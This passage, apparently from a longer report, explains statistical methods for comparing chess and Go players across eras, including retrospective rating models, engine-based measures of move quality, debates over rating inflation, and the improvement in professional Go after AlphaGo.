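The surviving evidence can be very thin. In *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, Edwards (2025) rates La Bourdonnais, Cochrane and Deschapelles from 21 rounds they played for stakes in Paris in 1821. In each round they played one another in turn until one of them had beaten both of the others. Only the number of rounds each man won survives. La Bourdonnais won 14, Deschapelles 6 and Cochrane 1. From these totals Edwards estimates that La Bourdonnais was about 122 Elo points stronger than Deschapelles and 298 stronger than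 Cochrane. Deschapelles was giving the other two a pawn and two moves, so the estimate describes his strength with that handicap. The players probably replayed drawn games, but nobody recorded how many. If there were many, the three were closer in strength than the totals suggest.

Draws complicate any comparison across periods, because they became much more common over the history of chess. Edwards considers a player who scores 48 points out of 72. With no draws, the standard model for ties rates him twice as strong as his opponent, a gap of 120 Elo points. If he gets the same 48 points from 32 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, the model rates him four times as strong, a gap of 241 points. Edwards therefore proposes estimating strengths first, counting a draw as half a win, and then estimating how prone the players are to draw.

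Coulom's Whole-History Rating replaces the imaginary match with an explicit assumption about how strength changes. In Elo points it is

$$R_i(t_2) - R_i(t_1) \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; w^2\,|t_2 - t_1|\right)$$

Before any results are included, the method assumes that each player's rating follows a random walk, so the change between two dates has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance proportional to the time between them. The parameter $w$ sets how much ratings can vary over time, from no change at $w = 0$ to almost independent ratings on each date when $w$ is very large. The method then looks for the most probable set of rating curves, one per player, given this assumption and all the results.

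Coulom got the best predictions for online Go players with $w^2$ = 14 Elo² per day, which allows a typical change of about 71 points in a year and 226 in ten years. The yearly figure is close to the 63 points that the Edo system allows, and Coulom says that his model, Edo and TrueSkill Through Time are almost identical. Dangauthier and colleagues found that a yearly change of 60 fitted chess best, but that is only about 23 Elo points, because a gap of 100 on their scale predicts about the same score as a gap of 38 Elo points. The numbers on their chart, which runs up to 3500, are therefore not comparable with FIDE ratings.

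### One pass forward and one pass back

TrueSkill Through Time describes each player's skill in each year by a mean and an uncertainty. The forward pass runs from the earliest year in the record to the last, and everyone starts with the same mean and a wide uncertainty. For each game, the program compares the result with the prediction, shifts the two players' means and usually narrows their uncertainties. It goes through the year's games repeatedly, removing each game's previous effect before adding the new one, until the order of the games no longer matters. Then it carries every estimate into the next year with the same mean and a slightly larger uncertainty, because skill may have changed in either direction.

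The backward pass starts from the last year and moves the evidence from a player's later games back one year at a time, again keeping the same mean and slightly increasing the uncertainty. The estimate for each year then combines the evidence from earlier years, later years and that year's own games, counting each piece once. Because this also changes the estimates of opponents, the program repeats the forward and backward passes until the estimates settle.

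Suppose players A and B both start at 1500 with an uncertainty of 400 and draw a 20-game match in the first year. In the second year, A's results against established players put her at 1900, give or take 50. After the forward pass, B is still at 1500. The backward pass then carries A's 1900 back to the first year, and if skill typically changes by 60 points a year, its uncertainty grows from 50 to 78. The starting guess of 1500 was so uncertain that it has little effect, so A's first-year rating rises to about 1885. Because B drew the match with her, his rises to about 1860. The next forward pass carries B's 1860 into the second year, when he played no games.

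The same procedure handles long absences. Bobby Fischer stopped playing after he won the world title in 1972 and came back for a rematch with Boris Spassky in 1992. Dangauthier and colleagues' estimate of his skill becomes very uncertain between those matches, then more certain again as the rematch approaches.

### What the prediction tests show

Coulom tested Whole-History Rating and other methods on games from KGS, an online Go server. He tuned each method on 726,648 games, then used it to predict the winners of 2,331,757 later ones. Landfried and Mocskos ran a similar test on 92,004 chess games, measuring the geometric mean of the probabilities each method gave to the actual results. Giving win, draw and loss equal probability would score 0.333. In both tests, each prediction used only earlier games.

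| Method | Go winners predicted | Average probability, chess |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 55.12% | 0.3552 |
| Skill that never changes | 55.67% | 0.3570 |
| TrueSkill, forward only | 55.54% | 0.3580 |
| Whole record (Whole-History Rating for Go, TrueSkill Through Time for chess) | 55.79% | 0.3584 |

The Go server pairs players of similar strength, which keeps every system's share of correct predictions near 50%. Whole-History Rating still predicted about two-thirds of a percentage point more games correctly than Elo. Over more than two million games, that is some 15,700 more correct predictions, far too large a lead to be luck.

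In both tests, a model that treats each player's skill as constant predicted results better than Elo. Coulom found this surprising, because many people on the server were beginners who improved quickly. Evidently most of the gain comes from using all the results, and little from tracking change. The tests are therefore only weak evidence that a method can follow change over a century. They are no evidence that it gets the overall level right, because each prediction is about two players who meet on the same day.

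Later games help estimate earlier ones. When Landfried and Mocskos let their program use every chess game except the one it was estimating, including later games, the average probability it gave to the actual results rose from 0.3584 to 0.3641.

Dangauthier and colleagues fitted their model to 3,505,366 chess games played between 1850 and 2006 by 206,059 people. They compared it with a naive forecaster that gives every game a 30.3% chance of a draw and splits the rest evenly between the two players. The log-probability of all the results, where closer to zero is better, was −3.95 million for the model and −4.23 million for the naive forecaster. But a direct calculation with those percentages gives about −3.84 million for the naive forecaster, so the basic model's advantage is doubtful. Dangauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two naive figures to approximations in their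 method. A second version of the model, which also estimates how well each player can force a draw, reached −3.66 million, which beats the naive forecaster on either figure.

Their curves show rising skill, with a noticeable increase among the top players since the 1980s. Whether this is direct evidence that chess improved depends on how the random walk affects an improvement that everyone shares.

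### Improvement that leaves no trace

Dangauthier and colleagues report the basic objection, which Edwards raised. If two equal players who play only each other learn of the same breakthrough in chess theory at the same time, each will keep scoring 50%, so their results won't show that either has improved.

The objection also applies to whole pools. Only the difference between two players' ratings on the day of a game matters, so adding any curve $g(t)$ to every rating $R_i(t)$ leaves the probability of every game result in history unchanged. This holds whether $g$ rises by 500 points between 1850 and 2006 or falls by the same amount.

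What settles the level is the random walk, because it makes large changes improbable. Leaving aside the starting guess for newcomers, the most probable solution is the one in which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R_i(t+1) - R_i(t)\right] = 0$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ players active in both years. The average change of continuing players comes out at zero in every year, whatever they learned. These players are the anchor of the scale, and the assumption that their average stays the same enters the calculation before any game does.

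Dangauthier and colleagues reply that the objection need not hold in a large pool, where knowledge spreads less perfectly and improvement may therefore show up in the ratings. They point to the marked improvement they find among the top players. Uneven learning does affect ratings, but the effect can be temporary. Suppose that 10 players in a pool of 100 learn something worth 100 points, and the other 90 learn it a year later. In the first year the ten pull ahead by 100 points. Because the average rating is fixed, their ratings rise by 90 and everyone else's fall by 10. In the second year the gap closes and all the ratings return to where they began, although everyone is now 100 points stronger.

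Improvement leaves a lasting trace when newcomers bring it in. If newcomers arrive knowing new ideas that veterans never learn, they score like players 100 points stronger, and the higher level remains after the veterans retire. The reply is therefore partly right, because a random-walk model can detect improvement that comes from one generation replacing another, but it misses whatever players of all ages learn together during their careers.

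The rise since the 1980s could also come from the initial rating, because TrueSkill Through Time gives every player the same initial mean of 1200. If the early records contain mostly masters and the later ones also include many weaker players, this places a master of 1900 near the average of his time and a master of 2000 far above it. A large share of the games in the database date from 1987 to 2006, so the apparent rise roughly coincides with the growth in records. Dangauthier and colleagues did not test how much of the rise this explains.

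Landfried and Mocskos nevertheless describe the method as "guaranteeing comparability" between estimates that are distant in time. They argue that passing information in both directions connects periods and communities that a forward-only method leaves apart. It does, and their example of three players with one win each shows how much that can matter. But the guarantee fails for Edwards's two players, because a string of even scores gives two flat lines however many forward and backward passes are run. Likewise, the three players would all come out at zero even if each of them had become much stronger between the first game and the last.

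They also applied their software to 447,000 tennis matches from 1915 to 2020. They were surprised to find that skill did not rise much, and that the best players of the 1980s reached about the level that Federer, Nadal and Djokovic had in 2020. This may be right, but the model would also produce this result if coaching and equipment had improved all the players of each generation equally.

Draws might offer a way around the objection. According to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), which tests its system on correspondence games, strong chess players draw more often than weak ones. If so, Edwards's two players would draw more often as they improved, and their results would show the change. But using this across decades requires the link between skill and draws to stay constant, and draws have other causes. Edwards mentions a model designed to study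 whether Soviet players colluded to draw with one another. Among the champions whose curves Dangauthier and colleagues plotted, only Fischer became less inclined to draw over time.

### Errors along a chain of generations

Match results connect distant champions, but only through many intermediate players. Elo's table of matches, which a later edition of his book extends to 1985, links Adolf Anderssen, a leading master of the 1860s, to Kasparov. Anderssen played Steinitz in 1866, Steinitz played Lasker in 1894, and Lasker played Capablanca in 1921. The chain continues through Alekhine, Euwe, Flohr and Botvinnik to Smyslov, who played Botvinnik in 1954 and Kasparov in 1984. A comparison along this chain is reliable only if each linking player was equally strong in both of his matches.

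A hypothetical chain of 20-year generations shows how far the scale could slip. In 1860 the typical master is rated 2400, and a young player of exactly that strength scores evenly against the masters. Over the next 20 years he gains 30 points of real skill from better books and opponents, but the method keeps his rating at 2400 because everyone else his age gains the same. In 1880 he scores evenly against a new generation, which therefore also gets a rating of 2400, although its true strength on the 1860 scale is 2430. One of the new players then becomes the bridge to 1900, and the process repeats for seven generations.

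| Year | True strength on the 1860 scale | Estimated rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 2400 | 2400 | 0 |
| 1880 | 2430 | 2400 | 30 |
| 1900 | 2460 | 2400 | 60 |
| 1920 | 2490 | 2400 | 90 |
| 1940 | 2520 | 2400 | 120 |
| 1960 | 2550 | 2400 | 150 |
| 1980 | 2580 | 2400 | 180 |
| 2000 | 2610 | 2400 | 210 |

The ratings present the masters of 1860 and 2000 as equals. In a match, the player from 2000 would score about 77%.

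More data would not remove the 210-point error, because it is the sum of seven errors with the same sign. More data would reduce only the chance error, which partly cancels across links. With one 100-game match per link, the chance error would be about 35 points per link and about 92 points over seven links. With 10,000 games per link, the total would be about 9 points. Elo's precaution of using many bridging players has the same limit, since averaging does not remove a gain that all the players share.

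The error can also go in the opposite direction. A bridging player usually meets the next generation late in his career, when he may be in decline. If he has lost 30 points and the method holds his rating steady, newcomers who play level with him get ratings 30 points too high. Elo allowed for ageing but not for shared learning. The net error depends on which effect is larger, and game results alone are not enough to determine that.

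The problem is smaller over the period that matters most for computers. AI Impacts estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beyond the champion. That is roughly two and a half of these generations, so at 30 points each the error is about 75 points. This is small compared with a climb of well over a thousand points, but it is enough to shift the date at which a program passes a particular human level.

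### Morphy, Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov

The methods differ in what they hold constant, and this affects how they rank the great players.

| Method | Games it uses | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Elo's averages | Master games since 1846, in five-year tables | A master's strength in mid-career, after an allowance for age |
| Chessmetrics | The previous two years | The level of recent opponents |
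| Edo | All known results from 1814 to 1947 | Roughly, the average of players active in successive years, and the spread of strengths among all players |
| Whole-History Rating | The whole record (tested on Go) | The average of continuing players, and the starting guess for newcomers |
| TrueSkill Through Time | The whole record (chess from 1850 to 2006) | The average of continuing players, and the starting guess for newcomers |

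Elo ranked players by their best five-year average. According to a reader's letter in *Chess Ratings*, this put Fischer, Capablanca, Botvinnik, Karpov and Lasker above Alekhine, who was rated 2690. Elo was more hesitant about Morphy, who played at a high level for only a year or two, because he thought so short a peak made it difficult to separate a player's strength from the effect of a new style on opponents who had not seen it. Kasparov, born in 1963, was a teenager when Elo's book first appeared, and the later edition stops in the mid-1980s, before most of his career.

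The Edo ratings cover results from 1814 to 1947, according to Edwards in *Chess and other board games*, so they can place Morphy and Capablanca on one scale but not Fischer or Kasparov. TrueSkill Through Time covers all four. It rates Kasparov the strongest, with Anand close enough to contend, and rates Morphy as remarkably strong for his time, even compared with the masters of the next 80 years.

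These verdicts are not equally reliable. A short chain of opponents links Fischer to Kasparov. Fischer beat Spassky in 1972, Spassky played Korchnoi in 1977 and Korchnoi played Kasparov in 1983. At the hypothetical rate of 30 points per generation, ratings would slip by about 16 points over those eleven years. They would slip by close to 200 between Morphy's best years and Kasparov's, so comparing those two depends far more on the assumption than on the games.

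Objections to such lists often have the same problem. The site *Chess Ratings* objects to one that put Marshall and Maróczy in the late 1920s level with Kevin Spraggett, a Canadian grandmaster of the 1980s. Both of the older men drew games with Capablanca in 1926, and the site calls it senseless to think Spraggett could have done so. This objection holds only if Capablanca in 1926 was much stronger than the grandmasters Spraggett could draw with, and the results from the two periods cannot settle whether he was.

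## Rating players by the quality of their moves

Even when the results of players from different eras cannot be compared, records of their moves survive, and a single chess program can evaluate them all in the same way. The engine, the part of the program that chooses moves, gives each position a value, usually in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. These values do not depend on who played or when, so a strong engine provides a standard independent of the rating pool.

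### Average error

The simplest measure is the average error, the mean value that a player loses per move. If $v^*_t$ is the value of the best move on turn $t$ and $v_t$ is the value of the move played, then over $T$ turns

$$\text{AE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(v^*_t - v_t\right)$$

A player who could have kept a level position but ends up 0.30 pawns worse has made an error of 0.30. A move that matches the engine's choice has an error of zero.

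Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used this measure to compare the fourteen world champions from Steinitz to Kramnik. They ran the open-source program Crafty on more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches. Capablanca had the lowest average error overall. The lowest in a single match was Kramnik's 0.0903 pawns per move against Kasparov in 2000. In the 2006 match between Kramnik and Topalov, Kramnik averaged 0.1220 and Topalov 0.1328.

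Capablanca led partly because he steered games into simple positions, where everyone makes fewer mistakes. Guid and Bratko therefore devised a measure of a position's complexity and confirmed that champions made more mistakes in more complex ones. They then estimated how each champion would have done if all had faced equally complex positions, and Kramnik came first.

Many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than some of the players it was assessing. Guid, Perez and Bratko examined this objection, and Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis with three stronger programs in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Every program, at every search depth, ranked Capablanca first, followed by a control group of other champions, then Euwe, then Steinitz. Crafty's occasional misjudgements affect all the players and largely cancel out over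 thousands of positions, so a fairly weak engine can rank players whose error rates differ clearly, but it cannot separate close rivals. Crafty put Karpov ahead of Kasparov, but Rybka 3, one of the strongest programs of its day, reversed them, and Fischer did much better under Rybka than under Crafty.

Error values change from one engine to the next. Guid and Bratko had ten program versions evaluate the same position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca at the same search depth, and the values ranged from +0.20 to −0.35. An average error of 0.12 therefore means little without the engine's name and search depth, and a curve drawn over several decades needs the same engine and depth throughout. Charles Sullivan, who analysed 617,446 positions from the champions' careers, limited the engine's time per position rather than its search depth, so it searched some positions more deeply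 than others. Guid and Bratko warn that his figures may not be comparable even with one another.

### From errors to an Elo-like number

Average error uses only two moves per turn, the best one and the one played. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, argue that the quality of the other available moves matters too. If five moves are about equally good, a strong player will choose each of them about a fifth of the time, but if one move is clearly best, the same player will nearly always play it. Their model therefore predicts the probability that a player of a given skill will make each possible move.

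They first have Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 moves in each position, to a reported depth of 13 plies (a ply is one move by one side). They leave out the first eight turns of each game, repetitions, and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

The next step rescales the errors. In a large collection of master games, Regan and colleagues found that players with an advantage of about half a pawn made almost twice the average error that they made in level positions. Since masters hardly play half as well once they are slightly ahead, the likelier explanation is that people perceive differences in value in proportion to the advantage one side already has. The model uses a scaled error

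$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_0} \frac{1}{1+|z|}\,dz$$

where $v_0$ is the value of the best move and $v_i$ that of move $i$. Losing half a pawn from a level position gives a scaled error of ln(1.5), or 0.41. Losing it from a two-pawn advantage gives ln(3/2.5), or 0.18.

Two numbers describe the player. The sensitivity $s$ reflects how well the player tells slightly inferior moves from the best one, and a lower value means finer discrimination. The consistency $c$ reflects how reliably the player avoids poor moves, and a higher value is better. The probabilities follow from

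$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move. (Regan and colleagues later printed the ratio of exponents the other way up, which would make bad moves likelier than good ones.)

Suppose a level position has three playable moves, the second 0.10 pawns worse than the first and the third 0.50 pawns worse, with all other moves ignored. Regan and Haworth's values for players rated 2700, $s$ = 0.078 and $c$ = 0.503, give the three moves probabilities of about 67%, 31% and 2%. Their values for players rated 1600, $s$ = 0.165 and $c$ = 0.431, give about 59%, 31% and 10%. Both players choose the second move about equally often, but the weaker player chooses the third about five times as often. The expected scaled error is about 0.04 for the stronger player and 0.07 for the weaker.

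Regan and Haworth rate a player by finding the $s$ and $c$ that best reproduce the moves in that player's games. Regan and colleagues then calculate the average error a player with those values would make over a standard set of positions. Because this set is the same for everyone, players who happened to face easy positions gain less from them than if they were rated by the average error in their own games.

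The last step turns the expected error, written AEe, into an Elo-like number. Regan and colleagues took games from 2006 to 2009 in which both players had ratings within about 10 points of 2700, 2600 and so on down to 2200. They calculated the expected error for each group and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413 \times \text{AEe}$$

The Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) is 3571 minus 15413 times the expected error. Games between players rated 2700 gave an expected error of 0.0572, so their IPR is 2689. Adding 0.001 to the expected error lowers the IPR by about 15 points.

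An intrinsic performance rating (IPR) does not depend on a player's results, but its scale comes from the FIDE pool of 2006 to 2009. An IPR of 2344 for a nineteenth-century master means that his moves were about as good as those of a player rated 2344 in those years. The rating is still relative, but the pool it refers to no longer changes.

The formula's highest possible rating is 3571, for a player who makes no errors. Regan and colleagues consider this reasonable, because if a 2800 player such as Kramnik can draw one game in fifty against some opponent, that opponent cannot be rated much above 3600. One draw in fifty is an expected score of 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points in the Elo formula. The agreement may be partly luck, since the 3571 figure is extrapolated almost 900 points beyond the strongest group used to fit the line.

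### How many moves make a rating

*Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) gives sample size as one reason to rate decisions instead of results. A professional might play 50 games in a busy year, but those games contain more than a thousand decisions.

An IPR from a single tournament rests on a much smaller sample and can be erratic. Regan and colleagues analysed 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open. Iryna Zenyuk's IPR, based on 93 moves, was 449 points above the rating implied by her results there, while Aman Hambleton's, based on 101 moves, was 178 points below his. IPRs from elite tournaments are equally erratic. At Linares, Kasparov's fell from 2813 in 1993 to 2481 in 1994, while Karpov's rose from 2569 to 2917.

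Group averages are steadier, and Regan and colleagues used them to check whether the Canadian or the FIDE list was less accurate, given the 94-point gap between them. For 21 players with enough moves for a closer comparison, the average rating was 2412 on FIDE's list and 2516 on the Canadian one, while the average IPR was 2557. This suggests that FIDE's ratings were about 145 points too low. When Regan and colleagues counted only games against opponents whom FIDE rated at 2400 or more, the average IPR fell by almost 100 points to 2459, which reduced the shortfall to 47 points. FIDE's ratings still look too low, but the same players had lower IPRs against strong opponents, even though the model adjusts for the positions they faced.

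### Move quality and drift since the 1970s

Regan and colleagues repeated the fit for games from 1991–94 and 1976–79, still using the line from 2006–09. If ratings had inflated, older players would show a higher Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) than modern players with the same official rating.

| FIDE rating | IPR, 1976–79 | IPR, 1991–94 | IPR, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | too few games | 2630 | 2690 |
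| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |
| 2200 | too few games | 2169 | 2213 |

The IPRs of the 1976–79 players average 11 points higher than those of their modern counterparts, which would mean slight inflation, while those of the 1991–94 players average 31 points lower, which would mean deflation. Regan and colleagues consider only the first three digits of an IPR significant, and neighbouring entries in the table differ by more than these averages. The table is good evidence against the popular belief that ratings have inflated by 100 to 150 points since about 1980, but it cannot rule out a drift of 20 or 30 points in either direction.

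They also plotted the average error in tournaments of equal strength as a four-year moving average. The lines mostly do not rise. For events with an average rating above 2650, the error has fallen since 1990, which suggests rating deflation at the very top.

Voigt found clearer deflation with a simpler method and far more games. He ran the engine Stockfish on more than 300,000 games, capped each error at five pawns, and averaged the loss per move for players in each rating range. From 1993 to 2004, players with similar ratings made about the same errors. After that, errors shrank at every rating level, so a player in 2019 was stronger than one with the same rating in 2000. Voigt also analyzed the errors by move number and concluded that better opening knowledge was not the only cause of the improvement.

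Erik Varend, an amateur analyst, reached the opposite conclusion. The Chessprogramming wiki lists his study as *Quality of play in chess and methods for measuring* (2014). In the forum thread *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, begun by modolief, he reported that FIDE ratings had risen slightly faster than skill, inflating by 5 points a decade, or 14.4 if he left out 1970 to 1974. He also reported "inflation" of 38 points a decade in Sonas's Chessmetrics ratings, but the top ratings there stayed about level while skill rose, which is usually called deflation.

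Regan replied in the same thread that without error bars nobody could tell whether a slope of 5 points a decade differed from zero. He also doubted that a straight line suited the data. Regan's chart for players rated 2600 had roughly the same shape as Varend's, falling from the late 1980s to about 2002 and then rising for about eight years. Varend called the resemblance a coincidence, because the charts measured different things, and described his own statistics as beginner's level.

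The three results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different years. Voigt found deflation between 2004 and 2019, while the latest games in Regan's three-period table are from 2009 and his chart for players rated 2600 ends with 2010–13. A straight line from 1970 to the 2010s, like Varend's, would average early inflation with any later deflation. Leaving out the first five years almost triples Varend's slope.

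Differences in method could easily explain the rest. On Regan's scale, 5 points correspond to a change of 0.0003 in expected error per move, and almost any difference in how analysts choose or treat games could produce a change that small. Regan uses only games at standard time limits from all-play-all events and small open tournaments, between players with nearly equal ratings, while Voigt's article describes no such filter. Voigt measures raw error without adjusting for complexity, so if elite chess has become calmer, his results would show improvement. The two also used different engines.

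Changes in playing conditions also affect the quality of moves. Until the 1990s, players often adjourned long games and analysed the position overnight, whereas many games now allow 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Having less time leads players to make more errors, which looks like rating inflation, while preparing with computers, widespread since about 2000, reduces errors and looks like deflation. Regan asked whether an analyst should correct for both before fitting a trend. Varend tried to allow for time by adding an hour of thinking to each adjourned game, but admitted the figure was somewhat arbitrary.

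Whether ratings need correcting for faster games depends on how one defines skill. If a rating of 2600 should stand for a certain quality of moves over the board, no correction is needed, because players make worse moves in faster games. A correction is essential if the rating should stand for the ability behind the moves, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

### Champions and generations

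Since an IPR needs only the moves, Regan and colleagues could calculate it for games played long before Elo's system existed.

| Player or event | IPR |
|---|---|
| Howard Staunton, all major matches | 1940 |
| Adolf Anderssen, London 1851 | 2004 |
| Paul Morphy, 59 most important games | 2344 |
| Wilhelm Steinitz, London 1883 | 2486 |
| Cambridge Springs 1904, top nine players | 2443 |
| St Petersburg 1914, finals | 2575 |
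| New York 1927 | 2580 |
| AVRO 1938 | 2605 |
| The Hague 1948 | 2639 |
| Curaçao 1962 | 2536 |
| Linares 1993 | 2521 |
| Linares 1994 | 2517 |
| Eleven elite events, 2006–2010 | 2576 to 2906 |

Staunton's rating is 1899 when based only on his match against Saint-Amant. Morphy's rating is 400 points above Staunton's overall figure, which agrees with the retrospective ratings that place Morphy far ahead of his time. His moves are still below the standard of the best tournaments of the early twentieth century.

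The figures from Regan and colleagues look more like two rises with a plateau between them than the steady progression they describe and compare with sporting records. The IPR rises by more than 600 points from Staunton to St Petersburg 1914, then hardly moves for 80 years. The eleven events of 2006 to 2010 average 2733, about 200 points above Linares in 1993 and 1994. Individual events are noisy, as Kasparov's and Karpov's results at Linares show, so the plateau could be partly chance. But the second rise coincides with the spread of computer preparation, and extending a smooth line of human improvement back from 2010 would misrate the players of the middle decades.

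Jean-Marc Alliot of the Toulouse computer science institute IRIT compared world chess champions with Stockfish, a much stronger engine. According to CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017), Stockfish ran for 62,000 hours of computing time on more than two million positions from all 26,000 games played by world champions since Steinitz. Alliot's model gives the probability and likely size of a mistake for each champion in each kind of position. He uses two champions' models to calculate how often each would win, draw or lose against the other.

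*Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) gives predicted scores between champions in their best years. Carlsen would score 54% against Fischer, 54% against Kasparov, 56% against Karpov and 57% against Smyslov, who held the title in the 1950s. By the Elo formula, a 57% score corresponds to a lead of only 49 points. Fischer ranks third, behind Carlsen and Kramnik.

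These gaps are smaller than the gaps in FIDE ratings. Fischer's highest official rating was 2785, 97 points below Carlsen's 2882, and a player with a 97-point lead should score 64%. If Alliot's 54% is right, Carlsen's real lead is 28 points and the other 69 come from inflation at the top of the list, about 16 points a decade. That is close to Varend's larger estimate and contradicts Regan's finding for the most elite tournaments. But two players' best years are a small sample, and the model may understate differences between champions in general.

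CNRS's *When artificial intelligence evaluates chess champions* reports that the model predicted the champions' results against one another better than Elo ratings did. The predictions are not entirely independent, because these games are among the 26,000 that Alliot used to build the models. Champions who met were also active at the same time, so predicting their results well does not show that the model correctly ranks players from different eras, such as Smyslov and Carlsen. Some results look odd, such as the 52% the model gives Alexander Khalifman against Karpov, which several readers of Friedel's article took as proof that something was wrong.

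A 2020 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* applied the same idea to ageing. It compared the moves in more than 24,000 games with an engine's choices, which gave a constant scale for following the same players across their careers. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* quotes the study's finding that performance rose steadily through the twentieth century. Within a career, performance rises, peaks and then declines, and over the long run this curve has shifted towards younger ages.

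Deflation could explain part of the younger peak age in Sonas's rating data, but move quality does not depend on rating points, so at least some of the shift towards younger peaks is real.

The authors also attribute the shift to differences between birth cohorts rather than to changes that affected all ages in the same period. They suggest that later generations had gained more experience by a given age, perhaps because of digital training. Retrospective ratings can detect this kind of improvement because the new generation beats the old one. But the attribution depends on a modelling assumption. Age always equals the current year minus the year of birth, so data alone cannot separate linear trends in age, period and cohort.

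### Go after AlphaGo

Go is the clearest case of a whole pool improving together. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 professionals could train with superhuman programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the quality of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021.

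Go engines estimate a probability of winning instead of an advantage in pawns. For each human move, Shin and colleagues had the engine KataGo choose its own move in the same position and simulate 10,000 game patterns to compare the two. Their index of decision quality is

$$\text{DQI} = 100\% - (\text{win rate of KataGo's move} - \text{win rate of the human move})$$

so a move that costs three percentage points scores 97. They looked only at the first 60 moves of a game, where learning from AI seems to be concentrated.

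The quality of human play barely changed for 66 years, then improved quickly after 2016–17. Shin and colleagues had expected more progress in the earlier period. After the change, ordinary moves scored 0.60 percentage points higher, with the player and the move number held constant. Novel moves, defined as the first move in each game to depart from all recorded games, improved by 1.11 points. Novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than ordinary ones before 2016, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

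Three results suggest that professionals did more than memorise the engine's moves. Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have left all known sequences. Players responded better even when the opponent had just departed from the engine's line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

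Using an engine to rate players who have trained with similar engines has another risk, because players can score higher by copying the engine's habits. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* uses a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, to replay 300 years of Go games. Human moves agreed with the program's increasingly often over the centuries, and much more often after 2017. Some of the increase must be imitation, but imitating the engine probably improves a Go player's moves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 5,185 and notes that no human has passed 3,900.

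Ratings don't show improvement that all professionals share, so a chart with a fixed line for "professional level" would treat the players of 2015 and 2021 as equally strong, even though the later players make better decisions. Shin and colleagues' figures do not convert directly into Elo points, because KataGo's win rates are based on engine-like play for the rest of the game, and humans often lose an advantage that an engine would turn into a win.

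### Memorised openings and easy games

Regan and Haworth skip the first eight turns because players know them by heart, but modern preparation often runs much deeper. As a rough calculation, suppose a 2400 player with an expected error of 0.0749 plays 32 analysed moves, from move 9 to move 40. If the player's generation knows two more of those moves perfectly than the previous generation did, the average error falls to 0.0702 and the IPR rises from 2417 to 2489. That 72-point rise is larger than any drift in the three-period table, though the real effect is probably smaller because players already make fewer errors in the opening than later on.

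Regan and colleagues answer that they measure the quality of the moves, whatever their source. This is fair for ranking people by how well they would score, since prepared moves win games too, but not for comparing the thinking of players across eras. Voigt's breakdown by move number is a better guide for that comparison because it shows whether errors also fell in positions that nobody had prepared.

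Draws cause a related problem. blaisem, a reader of Friedel's article, described a game in which both players follow 20 moves of theory, exchange pieces and agree a draw. Such a game contains hardly any errors but shows little about either player. Masters of earlier periods more often chose risky moves to unsettle an opponent, and the engine counts those as mistakes. Alliot himself pointed out that when players are certain to win, many choose the simplest move over the best one.

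The Regan–Haworth model can correct for the difficulty of a player's own positions, but not for the problems the player sets for the opponent, so Regan and colleagues suspect that it may favour positional players over tactical ones. It also treats each turn as an independent choice, although a player's moves are often part of a plan.

### Machines above the yardstick

Changing the engine requires new constants as well as new computation. The constants 3571 and 15413 in the IPR formula apply only to Rybka 3 at reported depth 13, and that analysis took six to eight hours of processor time per game on the hardware of the time. Regan explained in the forum thread that he had not yet updated his compendium with newer engines because he wanted a model that made reliable predictions for every move in a position, including the poor ones.

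*Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that average difference measures a player's distance from the reference engine, not error itself. It adds that an engine trained on certain players' games may favour their style. For humans much weaker than the engine, distance is a good proxy for error, because the engine is usually right when they disagree.

Intrinsic performance ratings (IPRs) fail for programs. Measured against its own choices, Rybka 3 at depth 13 would have an expected error of zero and an IPR of 3571. Yet Larry Kaufman, who helped design it, put its playing strength at depth 14 at about 2750, and Regan and Haworth infer 2650 to 2700 at depth 13, so the IPR would be about 900 points too high. A program 300 points stronger than Rybka would often choose better moves, but the formula would count them as errors and rate it below Rybka.

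A weak program from the 1970s or 1980s avoids this problem, because Rybka was far stronger. Its IPR would still be doubtful, since Regan and Haworth fitted the scaling of errors and the probabilities of moves to human games, and programs make different mistakes. They rarely overlook a short tactical sequence, and they do not get tired or rush before a time limit at move 40, where Regan and colleagues found human errors to be sharply higher.

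With a stronger reference engine, the method can rate stronger players, but it still fails for the strongest program of the day because no stronger engine exists to measure that program's mistakes. The exception in chess is the tablebase, a database of the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Tablebases cover only the last moves of games that get that far.

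## Connecting machine ratings to human ratings

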